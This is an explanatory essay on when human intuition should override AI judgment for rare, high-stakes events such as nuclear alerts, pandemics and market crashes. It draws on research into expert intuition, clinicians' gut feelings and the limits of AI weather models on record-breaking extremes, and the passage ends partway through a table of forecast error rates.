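# When human intuition should override AI judgment if outcomes are almost never known

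## The question, and the ideas needed to ask it

People now make many important decisions after seeing a machine's assessment. A radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, and a loan officer sees a credit score before meeting the borrower. When the person's judgment differs from the machine's, someone has to choose which to act on. In ordinary work, a sensible way to choose is to check how often each has been right.

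Some decisions offer no such record. An officer at a missile-warning centre must judge whether the attack on the screen is real. A health minister must judge whether a few dozen unusual pneumonia cases are the start of a pandemic, and an exchange official whether a bad morning of trading is the start of a crash. These events are so rare that a career can pass without one.

The usual reason for distrusting an officer's hunch in these cases, lack of practice, also applies to the warning system the officer would be overruling. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that skilled intuition needs a regular environment and a chance to learn its regularities. Nobody gets that chance from an event that has not happened. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automation in nuclear forces, points to the "(thankful) lack of extensive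 real-world data on nuclear war" with which to train a warning system.

American records from the Cold War show how little a track record can prove. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980) counted 78 conferences that command posts held in 1979 to evaluate possible threats to North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. Four times in those two years, an alarm led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference. The last stage, a missile attack conference, brings in the president, and none had ever taken place. A device that always displayed "no attack" would have been right all 147 times, as would an officer who dismissed every alarm, but the device would have been useless because it could never warn of a real attack.

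Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, describe the general problem that people learn in one setting and apply what they learned in another, which sometimes contains cases missing from the first. More experience of the same kind may not help, and they write that it is unclear, even in principle, how to correct for the missing observations. They study human learning but note that machine-learning specialists worry about the same mismatch.

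### The basic terms

*Outcome feedback* means learning, after a judgment, whether it was right. A cook who tastes the soup gets it immediately. But the decision itself often prevents this feedback. In an example from Hogarth and colleagues, a personnel manager hires only applicants with high test scores, and so never learns how the low scorers would have performed.

An *intuition* is a judgment that comes to mind without conscious reasoning, and the person may be unable to say what it is based on. For example, someone might hear from two words on the phone that a friend is tired. Kahneman and Klein adopt the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's account, in which skilled intuition is simply recognition, where a cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory. They add that people can't tell a correct intuition from a mistaken one by how it feels.

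An *AI judgment* is a forecast, classification or recommendation that a trained or programmed system produces. One example is a spam filter's classification of an email. This broad definition also includes the output of the 1980 warning network, whose satellites compared infrared signatures with those of earlier Soviet missiles.

A smoke alarm will do for the next four terms. If it shrieks at burnt toast, that is a *false alarm*; if it stays silent while the kitchen burns, that is a *miss*. The *base rate* is how often the event occurs before anyone considers evidence about the present case. Suppose fire breaks out on one night in 10,000. Suppose also that the alarm sounds on 95% of nights with a fire and on 1% of nights without. The *likelihood ratio* of the alarm is then 95 to 1: the sound is 95 times more probable if there is a fire than if there is not. To combine the two, multiply the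 odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio:

odds after the alarm = odds before × likelihood ratio = (1 / 9,999) × 95 ≈ 1 / 105

So only about one alarm in a hundred means a fire, even though the device is good. A rate this low is normal for rare events.

A smoke alarm's manufacturer can light fires and count how often the alarm sounds. With nuclear warnings, we can measure the chance of an alarming signal when there is *no* attack, because false indications are plentiful. But we have to estimate the chance of that signal in a real attack from test launches, physics and guesses about the enemy's plan, and there are no events from which to calculate the base rate of attacks.

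Even where history supplies some events, the base rate depends on what one counts and how. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response* (2009) puts influenza pandemics at intervals of 10 to 50 years since the 16th century. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) instead ranks epidemics since 1600 by deaths per year as a share of world population. On that measure, an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 occurs about once every 129 years on average, and one as intense as the 1918 influenza about once every 879. The 879-year figure comes from a model in which the rate at which new epidemics emerge varies over time. A conventional method that holds the rate constant gives 235 years.

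People may also fail to use a machine's advice as the formula requires. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process) is a 2026 experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation. It suggests that people may not treat an opaque algorithm's verbal recommendation as a signal with a known likelihood ratio. Participants received no explicit feedback, much like someone watching for an event that never happens.

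*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. Checking this takes a little over three months. For an event with a 1% chance each year, a hundred yearly forecasts take a century, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect one event in that time.

*Deference* means fully or partly adopting another's judgment in place of one's own. A driver who believes the road is clear but follows the navigation app's detour defers fully. Deference is partial if the driver estimates a 20% chance of a traffic jam, sees that the app shows 60%, and settles on 40%.

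### What counts as an override

An *override* is a human decision to act against the system's output, made with knowledge of that output. A doctor who never opens the software's report has ignored its advice rather than overridden it, so if her diagnosis differs from the software's, the difference doesn't show how well she judges when to override it.

Refusing to approve a recommendation is an override, and how the refusal works depends on the system's design. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* sets out the standard distinction. With a human "in the loop", a weapon cannot engage a target until an operator selects and authorises it. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself unless the operator stops it. An operator who does nothing therefore blocks the action in the first design and allows it in the second.

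Averaging two opinions is different again, because neither side prevails. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two ways of using an AI system on the same question. In one, a person answers, sees the AI's answer and decides whether to switch. In the other, the person and the AI answer independently, and another person breaks the tie if they differ. If the person and the AI each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, both are right in 64% of cases and they disagree in 32%. A tiebreaker who is also 80% accurate decides four-fifths of those disagreements correctly, which brings the total to 89.6%. To match that, a person with an AI adviser must follow correct advice 60 percentage points more often than wrong advice when the two disagree. If everyone is right only 60% of the time, a gap of 20 points is enough.

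That gap is the skill that overriding depends on. Someone can read scans well and still be poor at telling when the software has misread one. Nobody can measure the gap directly for events that hardly ever happen.

Overrides come in three kinds. A person can *veto* an action the output calls for, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a missile alarm to be false. A person can *start* an action the output does not call for, as when a health official orders airport testing while the models still rate the outbreak as minor. Or a person can *pause* an action, as when an exchange stops trading for 15 minutes while automated sell orders pile up.

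A person has to judge the danger itself before vetoing an action or starting one. They can pause without doing so, as long as they believe that things will be clearer in fifteen minutes and that waiting will not do much harm. That makes pausing attractive wherever it is possible, but in some emergencies there isn't time to wait that long.

### Three domains

Nuclear alerts, pandemics and market crashes are all rare and all serious, and they differ in most other respects.

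| | Nuclear alert | Pandemic | Market crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the event occurs | A nuclear missile attack on a nuclear-armed state: never so far. Possible threats needing evaluation: dozens a year around 1980 | Influenza pandemics every 10 to 50 years; severe ones much less often | Falls like those of 1929 and 1987: a few in a century |
| Time to decide | Minutes | Days to weeks | Seconds to hours |
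| Worse error | Acting on a false alarm | Usually a miss | Unclear; it depends on the action |
| Can the action be undone? | A launch cannot | Partly: restrictions can end, but lost income and schooling do not come back | A trading halt, easily; a forced sale, hardly |
| What anyone learns afterwards | That the alarm was false; not whether the same people would have recognised a real one | Whether the disease spread; not what would have happened under another policy | Where prices went; not where they would have gone without the intervention |

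The nuclear column is the most extreme. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, estimates that missiles would take around 30 minutes to arrive from Russian territory and perhaps half that from submarines near the coast. Some analysts think that, after the mechanical and administrative steps, the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. An earlier Congressional Research Service briefing (2020) cites Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, as saying that after an order to launch immediately, land-based missiles fire in two minutes and submarines in fifteen, and the order cannot be reversed.

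Some argue that a false alarm is a worse error than a miss, even though a miss means failing to detect an incoming nuclear attack. American submarines might survive the attack, so a president who waits may still be able to retaliate, while a president who launches on a false warning has begun a nuclear war. This ranking is open to dispute. *Out of the Loop Again* notes that a missed attack may make a first strike more likely to succeed, and defenders of prompt launch argue that having the option helps deter an attack.

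Pandemics are not sharply defined events, and their severity varies widely. *Pandemic Influenza (Human)*, from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), puts the toll of the 1918 pandemic at up to 50 million deaths and that of the 2009 pandemic at 100,000 to 400,000. A response in proportion to the first would have been far too large for the second, but officials have to act before they know which kind they face. On 17 May 2026 the head of the World Health Organization determined that an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda was an international public health emergency. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) adds that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a *pandemic* emergency. When officials act early on such a judgment and the disease dies out, the outcome looks the same whether the action worked or was unnecessary.

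Very little of the feedback that traders get applies to crashes, even though markets seem to offer the most feedback of the three domains, since prices move all day and every trader learns the result. Markets also react to forecasts in a way that viruses do not, which creates a difficulty that the other two domains lack. Kahneman and Klein point out that if public information could predict how a stock would do, the price would already reflect it. Similarly, traders would start selling as soon as enough of them knew of a cue that reliably predicted a crash.

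### Accuracy, cost and entitlement

Arguments about human control of AI often fail to separate the questions of who is more accurate, whose errors do more harm, and who is entitled to decide. A good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

The more accurate of two decision-makers can easily do more harm. A smoke alarm that goes off for toast ten times a year but never misses a fire is better than one that makes a single mistake in ten years by staying silent during a fire, even though the first makes far more errors. Similarly, a person who is wrong more often than an AI system may still be the better one to trust with a particular decision if the person's mistakes are mostly minor and the system's are not. The same can be true of an AI system that is wrong more often than a person.

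Entitlement is a matter of law and legitimacy. In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and the Congressional Research Service states that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. This authority doesn't depend on the president's skill at interpreting radar data. International commitments to human control don't depend on such skill either. According to the Arms Control Association, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty have all affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. Russia describes the human decision-maker as the one responsible for using force. These are reasons for a human to decide even if a machine were the better judge.

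They do not ensure that the human will decide well. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, the journalist Joshua Keating (2026) recounts a CNN report from September 2026 about an American plan to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. The plan rested on an "entirely false" intelligence report, in which an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. Military planes were already in the air when the error was discovered. Humans were in the loop throughout, and they had believed the intelligence report. In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient" for nuclear operations.

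A person with full authority to decide can still follow the machine. A president who launches because the warning system reports an attack has legally exercised human control while psychologically deferring completely to the system. So even when the law is clear about who decides, that person still has to work out how much weight to give the system's report and how much to give a feeling that something about it is wrong.

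## When an expert's intuition deserves trust

A feeling that something is wrong can come from years of practice or from nothing in particular, and the person who has it can't tell which by introspection. Someone else who knows how that person learned has a better chance. Kahneman and Klein worked out what to look for, and their agreement carries some weight because they began as opponents. Klein had spent much of his career promoting expert intuition, and Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments that found flaws in intuitive judgments.

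Klein belongs to a tradition called naturalistic decision making, whose researchers study experienced people at work. It grew out of research on chess masters, who see promising moves quickly because they recognise patterns, by one estimate 50,000 to 100,000 of them. In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues asked how the commanders of firefighting crews choose what to do when there is no time to compare options properly. They expected to find commanders weighing two possibilities. Usually the commanders thought of only one, and one was enough. Klein's account of how this works is the *recognition-primed decision* model:

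1. The commander recognises a familiar kind of fire, and a plausible action comes to mind.
2. The commander imagines carrying out that action in this particular building.
3. If it would work, the commander orders it. If it has a flaw, the commander changes it.
4. If the flaw has no easy fix, the commander turns to the next most plausible action and imagines that one.

Only the recognition is intuitive. Imagining the action is deliberate, so even a very fast decision can include a check.

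Some nurses in newborn intensive care could spot babies who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular babies and drew out a set of cues, some of which no nursing or medical publication had yet described. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and then built a training programme for new nurses. The nurses' initial inability to explain their judgments therefore didn't mean they were guessing.

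Researchers in Kahneman's tradition, called heuristics and biases, look for systematic errors in quick judgments. His formative experience, very different from Klein's, came in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After the field tests and interview, he felt he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. The officer school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of knowing each candidate remained as strong as ever. Kahneman named this the *illusion of validity*.

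### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein agreed that two conditions separate the nurses from the young Kahneman. First, the situation must offer *valid cues*, which are observable signs reliably connected to what will happen. A setting where these connections are stable is a *high-validity environment*. The cues have to exist, but the person needn't be able to name them, just as a small child can tell a dog from a cat without saying how. There are very probably early signs that a burning building is about to collapse or that a baby is about to fall ill.

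The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues. This means prolonged practice, with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

High validity doesn't require certainty. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can learn which bets are favourable. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same group as poker, but that isn't a reason to trust intuition about missile warnings, because nobody has had the practice with real nuclear attacks that soldiers have had with battles.

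An expert's confidence is not one of the two conditions. People feel sure when their evidence is consistent, even if it is poor. They therefore become overconfident when weak evidence is repeated, as when three alarming messages agree because they all come from one faulty sensor.

The psychologist James Shanteau had reached similar conclusions in 1992 by comparing professions. He found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Shanteau attributed the difference to their tasks. Experts did well where outcomes were predictable, experience was plentiful and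 feedback was good, and it helped if what they were judging didn't change. For example, a photo interpreter and an intelligence analyst may study the same foreign army, but the analyst has to predict what a government will do rather than identify what is in a picture. Education and standing don't explain the difference, since grain inspectors did well and court judges did badly.

If there are no valid cues, practice can't help. Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years studying experts' long-range forecasts of political and economic events. His 2005 results showed that highly educated, experienced experts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task. They suggest that the 20th century would surely have been very different if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could have known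 how.

Tetlock's result is stronger evidence against intuition in some of the three domains than in others. Predicting whether a market fall will become a crash means forecasting a complicated human system, much as the experts he studied did. Judging whether missiles are in the air now is a matter of detecting something that has already happened, and missiles produce heat and radar echoes. Valid cues to a missile attack therefore very probably exist, but nobody has had the chance to learn them from attacks.

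Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise*, real skill in some of a profession's tasks and none in others, and they think it is the rule. An auditor who is good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters are good at predicting rain. In research cited by Larrick and Feiler (2015) in *Expertise in Decision Making*, it rained on 90% of the occasions when forecasters had given it a 90% chance. They are less successful with hail. Both professionals and the people watching them find it hard to tell which tasks the skill covers.

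### How experience teaches the wrong lesson

Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* when its feedback is quick, clear and accurate, and *wicked* when feedback is missing or misleading, so that experience teaches the wrong lesson. Larrick and Feiler compare a kind environment to a video game in which a player who misjudges a jump dies and immediately gets another try. Outside video games, feedback can fail in at least five ways.

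Sometimes doctors never get feedback on a diagnosis. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* points out that a patient with a wrong diagnosis may never receive the right one, and if another doctor does find it, the first may not hear. Autopsies, which used to reveal such mistakes, have become uncommon.

Finance professionals and intelligence analysts get ample feedback on their short-term judgments but very little on their long-term ones, because those outcomes are delayed. Kahneman and Klein suspect that the confidence these experts earn from their short-term judgments carries over to their long-term ones.

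Feedback can also be ambiguous. An emergency doctor may learn that a patient recovered, but later treatment and the patient's own behaviour affected the result too.

The decision itself may hide the outcome. A shop manager with unsold stock knows exactly how far the order exceeded demand, but one who sells out knows only that demand was higher than the order. Larrick and Feiler report that people who learn under these conditions come to underestimate demand, even with training and a financial incentive to be accurate.

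Feedback is most misleading when a judgment causes the outcome it predicts. Hogarth's example is an early 20th-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands. The patients he picked out did fall ill, because he was infecting them. His feedback seemed excellent, so every case would have made him trust his intuition more.

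Hidden outcomes can make a worthless method look good, a problem that Einhorn and Hogarth raised in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978) when they asked why people keep faith in poor judgment. Section 1's personnel manager, who never sees how rejected applicants would have done, shows how it happens once there are numbers to work with. Suppose 100 people apply for jobs and 70 of them would succeed. The employer believes he has an eye for talent, but in effect he hires 50 at random. On average, 35 of the 50 succeed:

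success rate he sees = 35 / 50 = 70%

He credits his eye for the 70% success rate among the 50 people he accepted, but 35 of the 50 he turned away would also have succeeded. So he was right about 35 of the people he accepted and 15 of those he rejected, which makes 50 correct decisions out of 100, no better than tossing a coin. The 70% was simply the base rate, just as an officer who dismisses every missile alarm has a perfect record only because attacks are rare.

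Being selected can also improve people's performance. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* (2026) describes how chosen athletes get coaching, funding and support, while the others often lose the conditions they needed to prove themselves. If training raised the success rate of our employer's recruits from 70% to 90%, he would see 45 good hires out of 50 and become even more confident in his ability to pick people.

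Selective feedback doesn't always mislead people. *Constructivist Coding* reports an experiment in which participants who learned from selective, biased feedback performed no worse for it. They seem to have used general knowledge of the task to reconstruct their experience, instead of just recording the outcomes they saw. This is encouraging for employers, who know a fair amount about jobs and people, but less so where the general knowledge is itself untested.

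### The argument against intuition in rare events

Put together, these findings give a simple argument for ignoring hunches about nuclear attacks, pandemics and crashes:

1. An intuition about some type of event deserves trust only if the person has learned valid cues to that type of event from feedback.
2. People who watch for nuclear attacks, pandemics and crashes get almost no feedback on the real thing.
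3. So their intuitions about whether the real thing is happening don't deserve trust.
4. A judgment that doesn't deserve trust has no authority to override a system's output.
5. So intuition has no authority in these domains.

The first premise has good support. The fourth is weaker than it looks, because how much authority an expert's intuition should have depends on the alternative, and the warning system has had no practice on real attacks either. An unskilled intuition can also be right. Kahneman and Klein hold only that such intuitions are less trustworthy than ones based on specific experience.

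Kahneman, the more sceptical of the two, also said in their joint interview with the consulting firm McKinsey that people under time pressure need to follow their intuition. A president with less than ten minutes to decide can't commission a study, so intuition is necessary even though it may not be accurate.

In the same interview, Klein and Kahneman expressed a disagreement that their joint paper had mostly played down. Klein would treat a gut feeling as important data to examine deliberately before acting on it, even in business decisions that fall short of high validity. Kahneman was warier of experts' intuition about problems that are unique or nearly so. His caution applies to nuclear attacks, pandemics and crashes.

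The second premise is the most open to objection, because people may learn something useful from other sources even though feedback on real cases is scarce.

### Borrowed skill and borrowed experience

Rare events have common parts, which an expert may have had plenty of practice judging. A doctor facing the first cases of a new disease has listened to thousands of chests, and a missile-warning officer may have seen a great many sensor readings. Fractionated expertise, meaning skill at some tasks in a field but not others, can therefore be a reason to trust intuition. Someone may have no skill at judging whether a pandemic has begun but plenty at judging whether a patient's pneumonia is unusual.

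Larrick and Feiler describe little transfer of expertise from one domain to another. Even within a domain, expertise can vanish abruptly, because skill from ordinary cases helps in a rare one only if the cues mean the same thing in both. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than weaker players do, but they lose the advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its structural supports. The firefighters had no opportunity to learn how such a fire behaves.

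Whether an expert's intuition deserves trust may also depend on how the evidence is presented. In an experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even when the photograph followed, than when they examined the photograph in their usual way. The list was accurate, but only some of its items were relevant. An expert who receives a machine's summary before the raw evidence, or in place of it, could lose some of the skill that makes a second opinion useful.

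Experience can also come second-hand. Kahneman and Klein count the fires a commander has imagined and discussed with colleagues as part of the learning. Trainees can also study rare cases in detail or rehearse them in simulators. Larrick and Feiler point out that nobody has to test mushrooms personally to learn which are poisonous, because earlier people were poisoned finding out.

Experts can learn from other people's experience, but only if someone has seen the outcome. Pandemics and financial crashes have left a few case histories to learn from. No nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so intuitions about one rest on theory and other people's imaginations. A whole profession can also pass on a mistake. Doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries. More recently, the financial industry widely adopted an elegant formula for how the risks of different investments move together,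 but it left out the way mortgage failures could spread as house prices fell.

### Noticing that something is odd

People who watch for rare events learn thoroughly what normal looks like. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise an abnormal situation as a mark of genuine expertise. For example, some physicians realise intuitively that a case fits no familiar category and start a deliberate search for the true diagnosis.

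An expert's sense that something is odd is better founded than their explanation of it, as the likelihood ratio shows. Suppose an officer knows from long experience that a certain pattern of readings turns up on one quiet day in a thousand. If it would also appear in half of all real attacks, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, and the pattern is a very serious warning. But if it would appear in only one real attack in a thousand, the ratio is 0.001 / 0.001 = 1, and the pattern is no evidence of an attack. The officer can learn from quiet days how unusual the pattern is, but not what it means, because that also depends on how often it would accompany an attack.

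So an officer can draw on thousands of ordinary days to judge that something is odd, but also needs knowledge of attacks to judge whether or not it is one. An officer who feels that an alarm doesn't look like a real attack is comparing it with something nobody has seen. An officer's intuition deserves more consideration when it matches the alarm to something familiar, such as last month's equipment fault.

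### Doctors' gut feelings about sick children

This can be tested in general practice, because serious infection in children is rare there and hospital records show who had it. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012), followed 3,890 children who saw general practitioners or community paediatricians in Flanders with an acute illness. At the end of each visit, before any further tests or referral, the doctor recorded two judgments. The first was a clinical impression of whether the illness looked serious, given the history and examination. The second was whether the doctor had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. A panel that did not know these answers later identified 21 children who had spent at least 24 hours in hospital with a serious infection.

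The useful group is the 3,369 children whose illness the doctors had assessed as not serious, because a gut feeling about one of them went against the doctor's own formal judgment. Doctors who answered "unsure" were counted as having the feeling.

| | Later in hospital with a serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling that something was wrong | 2 | 44 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

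likelihood ratio = (2 / 6) / (44 / 3,363) ≈ 25.5

When a doctor had the feeling, the chance of a serious infection rose from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 23. Acting on it could have prevented two of the six misses but would have caused 44 false alarms. These figures are impressive for a feeling the doctors couldn't fully explain, but they are based on only six missed infections, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide. They run from 7.9 to 82 for the likelihood ratio and from 4% to 100% for the share of misses avoided.

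Much of the doctors' gut feeling seems to have come from noticing a departure from normal. The odds that a doctor had the feeling were about 36 times higher when the parents were concerned that this illness was different from earlier ones. Parents usually have little medical training, but they know what their child is normally like. The researchers had told the doctors that an unusually anxious mother might prompt such a feeling, which may have strengthened the link. Van den Bruel and colleagues cite other research, on chest pain and on children's behavioural problems, in which gut feeling also seemed to depend much more on knowing what is normal than on knowing the dangerous condition.

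The doctors were less good at saying what was wrong. Nine of the 21 children with serious infections were not referred at the first visit, and in four of those nine cases the doctor had felt that something was wrong. One of the four children had a bacterial infection of the lymph vessels, which the doctor took for viral gastroenteritis and a cold-like infection. The other three had pneumonia, which their doctors recorded as a viral illness, an asthma attack, and a viral illness with "pneumonia?" in brackets. In another of the nine cases, the doctor correctly suspected a kidney infection but reported no gut feeling. These are only a few cases, but they fit the idea that sensing trouble and identifying it are separate abilities.

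A larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), found much less value in gut feeling. It examined 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Children about whom the clinician had a gut feeling were more than twice as likely to enter hospital within 30 days, but the difference almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for signs such as wheezing. The adjusted comparison is the right one for deciding whether to override an AI, because a hunch that only repeats what is already on the chart gives no reason to depart from the AI's judgment. Clinicians still acted on the feeling, prescribing antibiotics to 82% of the children who prompted it and 26% of the rest.

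The English clinicians reported the feeling in 20% of children, which suggests that many used it to mean only that the child was ill. The Belgian clinicians reported it in about 1% of children with a reassuring assessment. The outcomes also differed, because the English hospital admissions included many viral and upper respiratory infections. These differences probably explain some, but not all, of the gap between the studies' results. When Turnbull and colleagues tried a narrower definition, closer to the Belgian one, they still found no clear link with admission. A smaller study in emergency care, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, also found that the feeling had limited value, especially when it came from trainees. A sense of reassurance that the illness would pass was more informative.

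Experience also didn't make the feeling more accurate in Belgium or England. Senior doctors in Belgium had it less often than junior ones, while more experienced clinicians in England had it more often. Turnbull and colleagues suggest this is probably because years of practice improve intuition only if practitioners find out what happened.

Even the favourable Belgian result supports only a modest response. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that a gut feeling lead to a full examination, advice from someone more experienced, and careful instructions to the parents on what to watch for. They don't suggest treating the child for whatever the doctor suspects. Forty-four false alarms are tolerable when each one leads only to a second look. In the domains where the danger is much rarer, the same feeling would be wrong far more often. If the chance of a real attack on a given night were one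 in a million, a hunch as informative as the Belgian doctors' would raise it to about one in 40,000.

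## What an AI system can learn when the event is rare

The Belgian doctors' hunches had some value because the doctors had examined so many ordinary children. An AI system's judgment needs a similar basis. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions apply to it almost unchanged: valid cues to the event must exist, and the system must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them.

A machine has an advantage over a person when valid cues are weak, but not when there are none. Kahneman and Klein accept that algorithms can detect faint regularities that people miss. Algorithms also apply them consistently, while people may judge the same case differently on different days.

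AI systems can also learn from past data faster than people can. An AI weather model can train on 37 years of global weather in about a week. But faster training doesn't add events to the historical record. If the record contains only two market crashes like those of 1929 and 1987, an AI system and a trader who reads history both have only two to learn from.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system learned from and the case it now faces. For example, a speech recogniser trained on Londoners may be used in Glasgow. Rare events involve distribution shift almost by definition, which raises the question of what else a system can learn from.

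### Four kinds of material

*Labelled outcomes* are past cases that include both the cue and the result, such as scans of patients whose diagnosis later became certain. They are the best training material, but rare events supply few or none. Training can make the shortage worse, because developers usually train a model to reduce its average error, and an event that occurs once in 10,000 cases hardly affects the average. Developers can give rare cases extra weight, but Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that this doesn't help with an event that is missing from the data.

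A language model learns from the written record, much as people learn second-hand from colleagues and books. The record supplies base rates, precedents and theories. It is a weaker guide to what the evidence looked like at the time, because people often write about a disaster after they know how it ended. Like other second-hand experience, it can also pass on a profession's mistakes. It contains no real case of a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state.

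Simulations can produce any number of cases with known answers. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They searched for small changes to the initial weather that would send it towards the US East Coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The resulting storm followed a path like Sandy's but was more intense, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Nobody has observed such a storm, but it is plausible.

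A simulated case is only as good as the simulator, though. Meteorologists have equations for the atmosphere, but nobody has comparable equations for how a government decides whether to launch missiles. Using generative AI to create the missing cases doesn't solve this problem. Sun and colleagues note that such models have not yet produced physically realistic extremes beyond those in their training data.

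The most plentiful data come from ordinary cases that share a mechanism with the rare one. A weak hurricane follows the same physics as a strong one, and a bad day on the stock market may involve the same forced selling as a crash. If a system could learn the mechanism from mild cases, the shortage of severe ones would matter much less.

### Removing the strongest storms

Sun and colleagues tested this directly on tropical cyclones. They used FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the world's weather six hours ahead and then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. They trained it on different versions of the weather from 1979 to 2015:

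- The full set contained everything.
- The depleted set left out every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data.
- The control set also lost a quarter of the data, but kept all the strong storms.

The researchers trained five copies of the model on each set, then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. With the full or control set, almost all the forecasts reached Category 5 strength, about a day late. With the depleted set, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first, then slowly recovering to a moderate Category 3 at most. When the researchers started the forecasts with a storm already stronger than any in the depleted set, the model predicted that it would weaken towards the levels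 found in that set.

Nothing in the output indicated a problem. The usual checks wouldn't have found one either, because the depleted model was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weak storms and even the paths of strong storms. An official who trusted it for its good record would have had no reason to override it.

The model could partly make up for a lack of strong storms in one ocean by learning from strong storms elsewhere. The researchers trained two more versions, one without the strong storms from the Western Pacific and one without those from the North Atlantic. Both versions predicted that every test storm in the ocean whose strong storms had been removed would intensify, many of them to Category 5, although they generally did less well than the model trained on the full set.

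The depleted set still contained plenty of storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help in the same way. They draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water. So a severe case from another place can substitute for a missing one, provided the same mechanism drives both.

That study tested one fairly old model on one type of weather, and Sun and colleagues say that applying the result to other models is speculation. Newer models fit the pattern in one case. In April 2024, a storm dropped 60 millimetres of rain on the area around Dubai in 12 hours. The most in the models' training data for that area was 33 millimetres. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three AI models predicted more than 50 millimetres five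 days ahead. The training data included many similar storms elsewhere with as much rain or more. The researchers found evidence that the models had learned from those storms, but no evidence that they had extrapolated from Dubai's weaker ones.

They call an event like Dubai's a *regional gray swan*, meaning that it is unprecedented in one place but an equally strong event of the same type has happened elsewhere. A *global gray swan* has no such counterpart anywhere. A market crash can be a regional gray swan if the same forced selling has already brought down another country's market. A nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state would be a global gray swan.

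### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather offers a broader test, because thousands of places break a record every year. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with the European weather centre's main high-resolution model, a physics-based model that calculates the weather from equations. Most of the AI models forecast temperature better overall, but the physics-based model was better on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap. They also tended to be wrong about the same events, so agreement among several AI models is weaker evidence that a forecast is right than it seems.

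Zhang's group scored the forecasts mainly on occasions when a record actually fell, which favours a model that predicts records too often. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then counted the false alarms as well, in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* For heat records in 2022, they found:

| Model | Share of actual records missed | Share of predicted records that did not happen |
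|---|---|---|
| European centre (physics-based) | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% |

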